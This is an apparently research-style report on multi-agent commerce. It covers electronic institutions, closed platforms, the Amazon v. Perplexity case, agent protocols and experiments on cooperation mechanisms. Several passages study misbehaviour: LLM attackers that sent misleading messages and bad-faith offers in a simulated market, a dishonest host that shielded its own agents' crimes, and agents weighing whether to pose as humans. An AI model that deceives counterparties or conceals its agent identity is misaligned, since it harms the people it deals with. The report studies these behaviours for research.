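The designer of an electronic institution specifies which roles agents can take, what stages their business goes through, which messages each role may send at each stage, and what obligations carry over to later stages. Anyone can build an agent for the institution, but each agent can communicate with others only through its own software intermediary, called a governor, which blocks any message the rules don't allow.

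Suppose an institution is auctioning the bicycle in this way, the price has fallen to $70, and an agent accepts. Its governor makes three checks:

1. Role. Only buyers may accept a price, so the governor would block a message from an agent registered as the seller.
2. Stage. The auction must still be open, and $70 must be the current price.
3. Obligations. The agent must not owe money for an earlier purchase, if the rules require buyers to pay before they bid again.

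If the message passes, the auction closes and the buyer's agent moves to the payment stage, which it cannot leave without paying. If the message fails, no other agent receives it. An agent therefore cannot bid out of turn, so the operator needs no fine for doing so.

The governor can check a message only against the institution's records, so it cannot determine whether the seller has registered a second agent as a buyer or whether the new latch is in place. A fixed list of messages also works better for selling fish than for selling second-hand bicycles, whose buyers may ask about anything. A platform for language-model agents could let them haggle in ordinary English but require them to record the final agreement on a form with fields for the item, price and delivery date, which software can check.

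### What an agent must know before it joins

An outside agent has to work out whether it can take part in an institution. Suppose a hotel's agent is considering whether to join an online travel agency that runs as an electronic institution. It can compare itself with the institution in several layers, each needing more information than the last.

- Messages. The agent must be able to send and receive the required types of message, such as a request for a room.
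- Meaning. Both sides must mean the same thing by each message. If the hotel quotes prices per night and the institution expects a price for the whole stay, every message will have the right form and the wrong content.
- Order. The agent's own procedure must fit the institution's. If the hotel confirms a room only after receiving a deposit, and the institution releases deposits only after confirmation, each will wait for the other forever.
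- Role. The agent must be willing to accept the duties of its role. For instance, the institution might require hotels to hold a room for 24 hours without charge, which the hotel's owner may not allow.

An intermediary inside the institution can help with these comparisons by keeping a description of each role and procedure. A language model can often resolve differences in vocabulary by itself, since it can read an explanation and convert the prices. But it should leave the decision to accept a burdensome duty to its owner.

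The agent also needs to know what the operator can do to it. A rule that lets the operator change fees without notice may matter more to the hotel than one that sets the booking format.

### The case for closing a platform

The argument for a closed environment has four premises:

1. An operator that controls entry can screen out incompetent and fraudulent agents.
2. It can list the remaining agents in one place and rate them, so that agents find suitable partners more easily.
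3. It can insure owners against their agents' mistakes.
4. It can expel agents that misbehave, so the others have a reason to behave well.

If these premises hold, honest agents will make deals in a closed environment that would be too risky in an open one. Rothschild and colleagues list the first three premises as possible benefits of walled gardens, which limit the outside agents that their users' agents may deal with.

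Screening agents before admission works best against faults that persist, such as a tendency to follow instructions hidden in a seller's message. But an owner can change an agent's instructions after it is admitted, so the operator has to repeat its tests or monitor how agents behave.

Insurance gives the operator a reason to screen agents well. Suppose a platform refunds every buyer who pays for a bicycle that never arrives. If 2% of 1,000 sales at $65 are fraudulent, the refunds cost $1,300. Better screening that cuts fraud to 0.5% saves the operator $975, so it is worth buying at any price below that. An operator that offers no refunds loses only customers, and perhaps only a few. However, owners who expect compensation may instruct their agents less carefully, so an insurer might make them bear part of each loss.

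Expulsion is already common. The restaurant-booking service Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Resy is using expulsion to keep all agents out, whereas the fourth premise concerns an operator that admits agents and expels only those that misbehave.

Expulsion deters cheating less when the agent's owner can find similar deals on another platform. Suppose an agent can gain 1 by breaking a promise, and its owner expects four more deals, each worth 2. If no other platform offers such deals, the owner loses 8 if the agent is expelled, so the agent keeps its promise. But if a rival platform would admit the agent as a newcomer, on terms that make each deal worth 1.8, the owner loses only 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is less than the agent gains by cheating.

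### The case against

The same calculation shows how an operator can exploit an owner who behaves well. The owner will accept up to 0.8 in extra fees before leaving for a rival platform, but the operator can charge almost 8 if there is no rival. This lock-in grows as the owner builds up ratings and a purchase history that other platforms do not recognise. Rothschild and colleagues, who compare walled gardens to today's app stores, warn that a few dominant firms could also limit competition and innovation.

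An operator may also favour its own agents. Everything-PR (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Meta and Perplexity among the firms whose assistants could complete purchases for American shoppers in November 2026, and notes that Amazon allowed only its own agents to do so on its site. Amazon may have good security reasons, but the restriction also protects its shopping assistant from competition. An operator can also favour its own products less obviously, for instance by listing them first. Rothschild and colleagues consider it very likely that strong central intermediaries would sell places in their rankings, much as search engines sell advertisements. Paid rankings undermine the second premise because they may not lead an agent to the most suitable partner.

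Closed systems can prevent cooperation even between agents whose goals don't conflict. Rothschild and colleagues give the example of a person with one assistant for work and another for private life, each confined to a different firm's system. The work assistant books a trip for Thursday, and the private assistant accepts a dentist's appointment for the same day. Both agents have the same goal, and a single message would have prevented the clash, but the two systems don't let them communicate.

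These harms all arise because the operator has its own interests. It gains by keeping out fraud, which is a premise of the case for closure, but it can also gain by keeping out competitors. Outsiders may struggle to tell which it is doing, because its tests, complaints and reasons for each expulsion are usually private. An independent appeal process and a published list of grounds for exclusion would help.

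### Whether competition restrains operators

A defender of closed platforms can reply that an operator that abuses its power will lose business to its rivals. Rothschild and colleagues expect agents to make it easier for customers to switch. A customer changing tax preparers today has to explain their finances again, whereas an assistant could pass on the details in seconds. If switching becomes this easy, they argue, intermediaries will compete fiercely and keep less of the profit.

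Recent dealings between AI firms and retailers partly support this. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let customers buy products within ChatGPT. Payments Dive reports that OpenAI later decided the feature was not flexible enough and let merchants use their own checkouts. Walmart then brought its own agent, Sparky, into ChatGPT, and customers now pay in a Walmart environment. Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce where we are now* adds that Walmart was disappointed with Instant Checkout's results, and cites Gap's technology chief as saying that Google's system gave merchants more control than OpenAI's. Large retailers could therefore get better terms by choosing between platforms.

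Ordinary customers have less bargaining power than Walmart, and they may not know when they have a reason to leave. In Anthropic's staff market, people whose agents ran on the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals as equally fair. Competition puts little pressure on an operator whose customers cannot tell that they are getting bad deals.

The reply also conflicts with the case for closure, because rival platforms that limit what an operator can charge also give an expelled cheat somewhere to go. In the example above, the owner's loss from expulsion and the highest extra fee were both 0.8, the amount the owner would lose by moving to the rival.

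Platforms could share records so that honest agents lose less by leaving and cheats lose more by being excluded. If an honest agent could take its good ratings to a rival, its owner would lose little by leaving, and the operator could not charge much extra. If the rival also learned of proven fraud, a cheat would lose far more than 0.8. Competing firms may be reluctant to help good customers leave, so they would probably share fraud records more willingly than good ratings. Sharing only fraud records would do further harm to an owner whom one operator had excluded by mistake.

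### Amazon v. Perplexity

A firm can also try to exclude agents through the courts. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the shopping assistant in its Comet browser. The complaint relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* Amazon alleged that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in violation of Amazon's terms of service.

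On 9 March 2026, a federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. The court found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the assistant's access, and that it made no difference whether customers had let the assistant into their accounts.

Perplexity appealed, with support from several digital-rights groups. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) asked the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision. They also represented the browser maker Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI. The Knight Institute at Columbia University, which filed another brief jointly with the American Civil Liberties Union, objected to using computer crime laws against tools that automate people's access to their own information.

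The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, as WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) points out. The reasoning, as Cooley summarises it, went roughly as follows:

1. The CFAA applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and access means entering the computer system itself.
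2. "Whoever" refers to a person or an organisation. The assistant is a tool, so it cannot itself be the one that accesses Amazon.
3. The assistant's requests reach Amazon from the customer's computer, never directly from Perplexity's servers.
4. The customer therefore accesses Amazon, with Perplexity's help, and Amazon is unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity.

In the third step, the court distinguished the case from an earlier one, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the defendant's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability. Courts are supposed to interpret unclear criminal statutes in favour of the accused.

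The judges were not persuaded that Amazon needed urgent protection either. Amazon had argued that the assistant might not choose the best product or price for a customer, but the judges considered this weak and abstract evidence of harm to Amazon. They also found its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing.

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the assistant "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the August ruling stands and the case returns to the district court. The courts appear to have issued no further ruling by early December.

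Because of the judges' reservation about agents with more autonomy or a direct link to the website, where an agent runs could affect its developer's legal position. An agent that shops from its developer's data centre while the customer's laptop is switched off would be closer to the Power Ventures case than one running on the laptop, even if both bought the same bicycle on the same instructions.

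Amazon could still sue Perplexity for breach of contract or for interfering with its property or business. A footnote in the opinion preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its user terms, so Amazon could enforce those terms against its customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asks what this means for Perplexity's users, who may now face the legal risk themselves. If every website could impose such terms, people might have to check each site's conditions before sending an agent there. But Amazon had made its objection clear, and website owners need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors.

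Goldman also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. The brokers apparently ran the software, but the court still held RMG liable on other legal theories. Amazon might similarly succeed against Perplexity with a different claim.

The ruling removed one legal means of acting against a developer, but left Amazon free to refuse any agent by blocking it technically or closing customers' accounts. Amazon barred Meta's agent Muse later in September. But a shop loses a customer when it closes an account, so a shop that relies on this penalty has a reason to find terms for admitting agents.

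### What open protocols settle

Common protocols make it cheaper to offer such terms. Without one, ten kinds of agent and 1,000 shops would need up to 10,000 separate connections. With one, each kind of agent and each shop implements the protocol once, for a total of 1,010 implementations. The backers of AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, add that separate systems are particularly hard on small shops, which cannot afford to build several, and that they make fraud harder to spot because no one can compare warning signs across them. AP2's backers naturally favour a common standard, but any shared protocol would reduce the number of connections in the same way.

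In A2A, a protocol for handing tasks from one agent to another, an agent publishes a card that describes its skills and how to contact it. Another agent can then send it a task and follow the task's progress from submission to completion or failure. If a bicycle workshop's agent needs to know the size of a wheel, it can mark the repair as waiting for information. The protocol does not check whether a repair the workshop reports as finished has actually been done.

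Buying something also requires a catalogue, a basket and a payment, and several protocols cover parts of this process. Google and Shopify developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which lets a shop tell agents what it sells and which services it supports. AAIF's *How does agentic commerce work* explains that UCP can run over A2A and can link a customer's loyalty account. OpenAI and Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) to let an agent complete a purchase within ChatGPT. AP2, which Google launched in 2025, provides evidence that the agent's owner agreed to pay. The owner signs a digital mandate that either approves a particular basket or sets limits in advance, such as any bicycle under $100. If the owner later disputes the payment, the shop can produce the mandate.

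A shop can adopt a protocol for its own agents or chosen partners and still exclude other agents that use it. Amazon barred Muse in September, the same month that a presentation by Handa (2026) listed Amazon and Meta among UCP's supporters.

### The Personal Agent Protocol

The Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, deals more directly with entry. Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, announced it with Meta on 6 October 2026. Their partners included Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Dina (2026) observed in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* that Stripe and Shopify had already joined a rival protocol run by Visa. Firms that want to reach the most customers can support both, so several standards may continue to coexist.

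The protocol's website, Personal Agent Protocol, describes an all-or-nothing situation in which a company either blocks an agent or lets it do everything its owner can. The protocol offers choices in between. A visit to a hotel's site might go like this:

1. Discovery. The agent reads a file at a standard address on the hotel's site. The file describes how to sign in and whether to use web pages, a direct software connection or the hotel's own agent.
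2. Guest access. The agent searches for rooms without identifying its owner.
3. Sign-in. If the task requires an account, the owner signs in on the hotel's own page, so the agent never needs to see the password. A hotel can also let the agent sign in for its owner.
4. Permission. The owner decides whether the agent may only view the account or also make changes.
5. Action. The agent books the room, with the owner's approval if the hotel requires it.

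The hotel decides which agents to allow and what they can do, and either the hotel or the owner can withdraw access later. This resembles the comparison an agent makes before joining an electronic institution, but the file describes one company's arrangements and leaves most of the conversation unscripted.

An early draft, *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026), goes further in some respects. It describes an extension that requires the owner to approve the exact version of an important action. If a hotel raised its price from $120 to $140 after the owner had agreed, the agent would need fresh approval. Each company also receives a different identifier for the same user, which protects privacy but makes it harder for companies to warn one another about a user who cheats.

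Sierra published the first draft on 9 October and version 1.0 on 13 November. The notices on Sierra's *Bret Taylor* page describe version 1.0 as switched on for everyone who uses Muse and enabled for every merchant on Shopify. But PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) checked three Shopify stores and one other company on 17 November and found that all four still published files in version 0.4, which an agent built only for 1.0 could not have used. Signed approvals and payments tied to them were still listed as planned.

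| Protocol | What it settles | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | How agents describe their skills and exchange tasks | Whether their messages are true |
| UCP | How a shop presents its products and services to agents | Which agents the shop will serve |
| ACP | How a customer can buy through ChatGPT | Whether the merchant and OpenAI agree on who controls the checkout |
| AP2 | What payment the owner authorised | Whether the goods match their description |
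| Personal Agent Protocol | How an agent finds a company, signs in and gets permission | Payment, and liability for the agent's mistakes |

Operators can also gain power under these protocols. The consultant Mark Neely argues that the profits from an open standard usually go to whoever controls the services around it. In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (2026), he asks who will run the directories where agents find companies and who will set the default permissions. Most customers will accept the defaults, so whoever chooses them effectively sets the rules. A firm that sees visits to many companies can also learn things about demand that no single shop can. Walled gardens could therefore reappear on top of an open protocol, much as a few search engines dominate access to an open web.

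Agents must also have a reason to use the protocol honestly. Suppose an agent saves its owner $5 worth of effort if a shop lets it in. If it poses as a human customer, it has a 90% chance of getting in and a 10% chance of losing its owner an account worth $20. Posing as a human is then worth an average of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = $2.50, so identifying itself is better only if the shop admits it more than half the time. With these invented figures, a shop that published the right file but turned away most agents would encourage them to keep posing as humans.

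## How the mechanisms compare in experiments

Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can all make cooperation worthwhile for self-interested agents. But language-model agents will cooperate only if they recognize and respond to the changed incentives. Most earlier experiments tested one mechanism at a time, with different agents and games, so their results were hard to compare. Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to test all four mechanisms on the same models in the same games.

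Contracts did best there, followed by mediators and repetition, with reputation last. In a larger simulated market with hostile agents, mediators again did well, but agents with contracts earned less than agents that could only talk.

### Six model configurations and four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told every agent to maximise its own total points. The agents played four social dilemmas:

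- Prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are the same as for the promises about the latch and the van.
- Public goods game. Three agents each have 1 point to keep or put into a pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally, so contributing a point returns only half a point to the contributor. Each agent gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
- Traveller's dilemma. Two agents each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each agent gets that many points. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the agent that named it and minus 2 for the other. Both would do well by naming 5, but each gains by naming slightly less than the other, which drives them down to 2.
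- Trust game. An investor decides whether to entrust another 4 points to a partner that already holds 1 of its points and will quadruple whatever it holds. The partner decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds equally. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does.

Every configuration played every other and a copy of itself, three times in each combination, making more than 50,000 decisions in all. Under repetition and reputation, agents could see the last three rounds, and play continued after each round with probability 0.8. Agents kept the same partners under repetition but were randomly assigned new ones each round under reputation. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design and the group voted. Each agent then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or, in the contract condition, whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only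 if everyone signed.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that each mechanism can support the cooperative outcome in equilibrium whenever every agent prefers that outcome to an equilibrium of the original game. Under repetition and reputation, the probability that play continues must also be high enough. The proof relies on the threat that agents will return to the worse equilibrium if someone cheats.

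Reputation also requires agents to know about their partners' earlier partners, so they can tell punishment from cheating. For a simpler record without this information, the proof establishes only a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which nobody gains by cheating as long as they expect punishment. The same is true of repetition and reputation with a short memory, as in the experiments. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not guarantee it, because universal defection is also an equilibrium under all four mechanisms.

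### The scores in each game

The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
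| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, with or without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games, but not out of concern for others. In some cases it identified one action as always better and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

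Contracts outscored mediation overall because of the public goods game. In the other three games, the two mechanisms scored within 0.05 of each other, and repetition outscored both in the trust game. Mediation did worse in the public goods game partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. If each agent is equally likely to be any of the six configurations, a pair includes neither of these models 44% of the time, but a group of three, as in the public goods game, includes neither only 30% of the time. A good contract is less vulnerable to such failures because it can make contributing an agent's best choice whatever the others do, as 94% of the contracts proposed in the public goods game did.

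The voting also helped, because a group needs only one good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal received everyone's approval 70–90% of the time. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde acknowledges that mediation and contracts may have succeeded partly because of this procedure, and that other versions of the four mechanisms could produce a different ranking.

The ranking can also reverse when the game changes. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, in which agents averaged 4.96 points out of a possible 5 with the simpler reputation record, 4.33 with contracts and 3.67 with no mechanism. Reputation therefore worked well when agents only had to reassure one another, but badly when they also had to resist a temptation to cheat.

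### What happens when better-scoring models spread

Owners would probably switch to models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which models that score above average gain population share and the rest lose it. All models started with equal shares. At each of 1,000 steps, the simulation calculated how well each model would do against the current mix and adjusted the shares accordingly.

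Two simple strategies show why the result depends on the mechanism. Suppose half the agents in a one-off prisoner's dilemma always keep their promises and half always break them. A promise-keeper averages 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, and a promise-breaker averages 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. Keepers earn 1 less than breakers whatever the mix, so breakers spread until no keepers remain, and the average payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.

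If the game repeats with a continuation probability of 0.8, and promise-keepers stop cooperating with anyone who cheats them, the expected payoffs match those of the workshop and the collector. A keeper expects 10 with another keeper and 4 with a breaker, while a breaker expects 7 with a keeper and 5 with another breaker. In an evenly mixed population, keepers average 7 and breakers 6, so the keepers spread. If keepers started as less than a quarter of the population, they would meet one another too rarely and die out.

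The models followed the same pattern. Without a mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, and the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. The score rose to 0.99 with repetition and to almost exactly 1 with mediation and contracts. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this calculation for reputation because partners changed every round, leaving no fixed match-ups to score.

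No model learned to cooperate during this process. The average rose partly because models that used the mechanisms badly lost their share of the population. Under mediation, for example, GPT-4o scored only 0.24 at the start and 0.25 against the final population. The result is encouraging for markets where owners can see which agents earn more and switch to them. But people in Anthropic's staff market did not notice that a weaker model was getting them worse prices, and owners like them would be much less likely to replace bad agents.

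### Why reputation did badly

Reputation can sustain cooperation only if agents build good records and others reward them for it. CoopEval's agents often did neither. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, when no agent had a record yet, every model except the two versions of Gemini defected 50–100% of the time. Many agents therefore had bad records from the start.

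Agents punished partners that had defected in the previous round by defecting against them 80–100% of the time. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

The promises about the latch and the van show how large the reward for a good record has to be. Keeping a promise lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and a partner's kept promise raises it by 2. Suppose partners look only at an agent's last action, and keep their promises with probability *g* if it cooperated and *b* if it defected. Cooperating now raises the agent's expected payoff in the next round by 0.8 × 2 × (*g* − *b*). This makes up for the loss only if *g* exceeds *b* by at least 0.625. If partners keep their promises to defectors 10% of the time, they must keep them to cooperators at least 72.5% of the time.

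The agents did not seem to reason this way. A higher continuation probability should make a good record more valuable, but in the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler record, average payoffs fell from 1.54 at 0.7 to 1.32 at 0.9. Under reputation, agents mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions in 58% of their explanations and never mentioned returning a favour. Tewolde suggests that a contract states the new incentives openly, whereas agents must work out what a record implies. The agents also had no agreed way of judging a record, so one might treat a defection as cheating and another as fair punishment.

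Groups add a further difficulty, because an agent that withholds its contribution to punish one member also hurts the others. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) analyses such games mathematically and finds that the stable ways of sustaining cooperation all require agents to help when everyone in the group has a good reputation and to stop if even one member has a bad one. It also describes current language models as too forgiving to enforce reputations reliably. In CoopEval, however, models treated recent defectors harshly. This difference suggests that how models treat a bad record depends on how the experiment presents it.

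Reputation has done better in other experiments. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites one in which self-interested language-model agents sustained cooperation through gossip, reading one another's messages before deciding how to act. A message such as "this agent cheated me" gives its readers a judgement that CoopEval's agents had to work out for themselves. Training may also help. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents learned to assign reputations and act on them, and they cooperated at high rates. Ordinary learning agents in the same games ended up defecting. However, helping in these games lowered an agent's payoff by only 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 0.5, a much milder dilemma than the one about the latch and the van.

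### A market with hostile agents

All the agents in CoopEval were trying to earn points for themselves, but an open environment may also contain agents that try to do harm. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* reports a simulation from July 2026 that included such agents. It began with 18 honest traders, all running on DeepSeek-V3. The experimenters called them honest to distinguish them from the attackers, but the traders were instructed to maximise their own payoff and were free to cheat.

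Each trader could make one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two, so it had to barter. It could trade only with its seven to nine neighbours. A trader that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back. The market ran for 200 rounds. After round 50, the experimenters added four agents programmed always to cheat. They added four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150.

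The table shows the average payoff of an honest trader, added up over the rounds. Traders could send messages under every mechanism.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no hostile agents | Rounds 151–200, 16 hostile agents | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator chosen by vote | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and add trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator with fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
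| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator, for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Contracts ranked near the bottom in this experiment, although they ranked first in CoopEval. An agent had to propose a contract, wait for its partner to sign and then deliver, and many partners rejected the contract or let it expire. Traders completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 with messages alone. They broke 21% of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty of 6. Contracts mostly added work while everyone was honest, but in the last 50 rounds, when almost half the agents were hostile, contracts did slightly better than messages alone.

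Traders in the messages-only market also had the benefits of repetition, because they dealt with the same few neighbours for up to 200 rounds and could see how often each had cheated them. Contracts and reputation scores therefore had less to add than in a one-off game.

Traders delegated 58% of trades to the mediator. Delegating took one step and cost nothing, and the traders' instructions may have encouraged it by describing it as "your strongest tool against defection".

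The experimenters then attacked the mediated market by replacing the scripted cheats with language-model agents instructed to reduce everyone else's payoffs. They refined the attack over six versions, the strongest of which combined misleading messages with bad-faith offers. Trade between honest agents fell, and their total payoff was 13.3% lower than in the market with scripted cheats (1,350 versus 1,556).

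The experimenters concluded that mediation was robust, meaning that under the strongest attack honest agents still had a positive total payoff relative to an equally attacked market with no mechanism. They did not run that comparison market, so they showed only that payoffs stayed positive. This is a weak test, since payoffs also stayed positive under all seven alternatives when the cheats were scripted, even in the market where traders paid to punish one another.

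They also ran each condition only once. The first version of the attack raised honest agents' payoffs by 14%, perhaps because the attackers were so ineffective that they provided useful trade. The gain may also have been due to chance, in which case chance could explain the 13.3% loss too. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports large differences between runs with identical rules in a different simulated society. The simulation is therefore better evidence that a mediated market can survive a determined attack than that it will lose about an eighth of its value.

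### Dishonest hosts and vague contracts

Both CoopEval and the market simulation assumed that mediators would follow their published rules. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested a similar assumption in a simulated town where agents could rob and attack one another. The agents belonged to three organisations, and in some runs one organisation also hosted the system that checked every action. An honest host prevented all crime, but a dishonest host let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its own false accusations.

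The other agents did nothing to protect themselves. They kept sending complaints to the host, and none proposed expelling any of the cheating organisation's agents. Owners therefore can't rely on their agents to abandon a dishonest mediator. When all three organisations checked a shared record instead, the same cheating produced no crimes or false convictions in ten runs. But Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the technology behind this record, and the agents had no way to attack it.

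The results also suggest why complaints and punishments did so badly in the market. After a penalty, an agent typically committed its next crime within one hour of simulated time. One agent, whose instructions encouraged crime, committed most of the crimes, so this result may not apply to agents with ordinary goals. Still, a mediator that makes cheating impossible does not depend on agents learning from punishment.

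Contracts in CoopEval were also unusually simple. Each set the number of points an agent would pay or receive for each action, and software enforced it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complicated case. Two agents crossed a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each move. Each agent had plenty of chips in one colour and none in another, so they often needed to pay for each other's moves. Without a contract, they broke about a third of their promises to pay.

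Some agents could negotiate a contract that listed exactly which squares each would pay for, and software then enforced it. This raised the average joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Others made their agreement in ordinary English, and a language model judged whether the agreement covered each move. On boards where neither agent could finish alone, both finished 79% of the time with the precise contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with the English agreement.

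Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few, so the agents still had to make further deals. Agents with an English contract proposed fewer than half as many further deals as the others, often because they thought the contract already gave them what they needed. A vague contract can therefore be worse than no contract if it leaves both sides overconfident.

### Results from newer models

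Developers have released stronger models since CoopEval, but nobody appears to have published a full rerun on models from late 2026. Stronger models might do better, since the weakest in the original test, GPT-4o and Qwen, had the most trouble with mediators and contracts. They might also be better at finding loopholes. Tewolde lists deceptive opponents and the exploitation of weaker agents among the problems still to study.

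Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, repeated part of the experiment with nine models, most of them newer. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma with no mechanism, all except GPT-4o again defected almost every time. But such results may depend on how the game is presented. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, warn that changing a task's framing or an agent's suggested role can dramatically change how current models behave. CoopEval's agents were told to maximise their own points, in games that stated every payoff exactly. An agent selling a bicycle has a less explicit goal and has to guess what the sale is worth to the buyer.

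Kundu and colleagues also tested a fifth mechanism, which gave each agent a score for how similarly it and its partner made decisions. An agent that expects its partner to make the same choice may decide that cooperating is best, as Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein argued in 1984. Suppose the agent promising the latch thinks its partner will match its choice with probability *s*, and will otherwise break its promise. Keeping the promise then yields 2*s* and breaking it yields 1, so the agent should keep it if *s* is above one-half. If the agent instead thinks its partner will otherwise make the opposite choice, the threshold rises to three-quarters.

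Six of the nine models defected when the similarity score was 0% and cooperated fully once it reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but stopped cooperating at higher scores. Kundu and colleagues rank similarity scores among the three best methods they tested, but the scores worked poorly with more than two players. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise, so a dishonest agent could probably get them to cooperate by giving a false score.

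## Cooperation that nobody designed

In CoopEval and the simulated barter market, researchers supplied mechanisms meant to make cooperation worthwhile. In 2026, agents on the social network Moltbook and agents being tested at OpenAI seemed to organise themselves without any such mechanism. Most of what looked like cooperation on Moltbook has simpler explanations. The OpenAI agents did work together, but they came from one developer and had similar instructions, so it is hard to tell why.

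### What would count as spontaneous

Cooperation is spontaneous if agents start helping one another in response to what the others do, without any owner, developer or platform operator telling them to or setting up a mechanism for it. Suppose fifty buyers' agents begin warning one another about a bicycle workshop that takes payment and never delivers. This might be spontaneous, but their models might all have been trained to warn people about fraud, the marketplace operator might have instructed every agent to report bad purchases, or the owner of a rival workshop might be typing the warnings.

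A different test would check each explanation:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training | Put the same agents in separate markets where they cannot read one another's posts | They post just as many warnings |
| Shared instructions | Remove the request for reports from the marketplace's instructions | The warnings stop |
| Hidden human direction | Compare the warnings with a record of what owners typed | The warnings follow owners' commands |
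| Spontaneous cooperation | Let some agents receive warnings and keep others from receiving any | Agents that have received useful warnings post more of their own |

More than one explanation can be partly right, since training affects everything a language model does. Researchers who study a public platform can rarely run such tests, because they see the posts but not the models, the owners' instructions or what the owners typed.

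### Moltbook's agents and their owners

Moltbook opened in late January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. It works like the discussion site Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that an owner can connect to models from various developers. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), registration is free and takes one message to the site. The owner then confirms the account by email and with a post on X. After that, the agent regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it, which usually means reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

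Moltbook reported over 1.5 million registered agents, but De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) found in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* that only 184,909 posted or commented between 27 January and 6 October. About 124,000 were active in the busiest week, during the launch, and weekly activity later fell by more than 90%.

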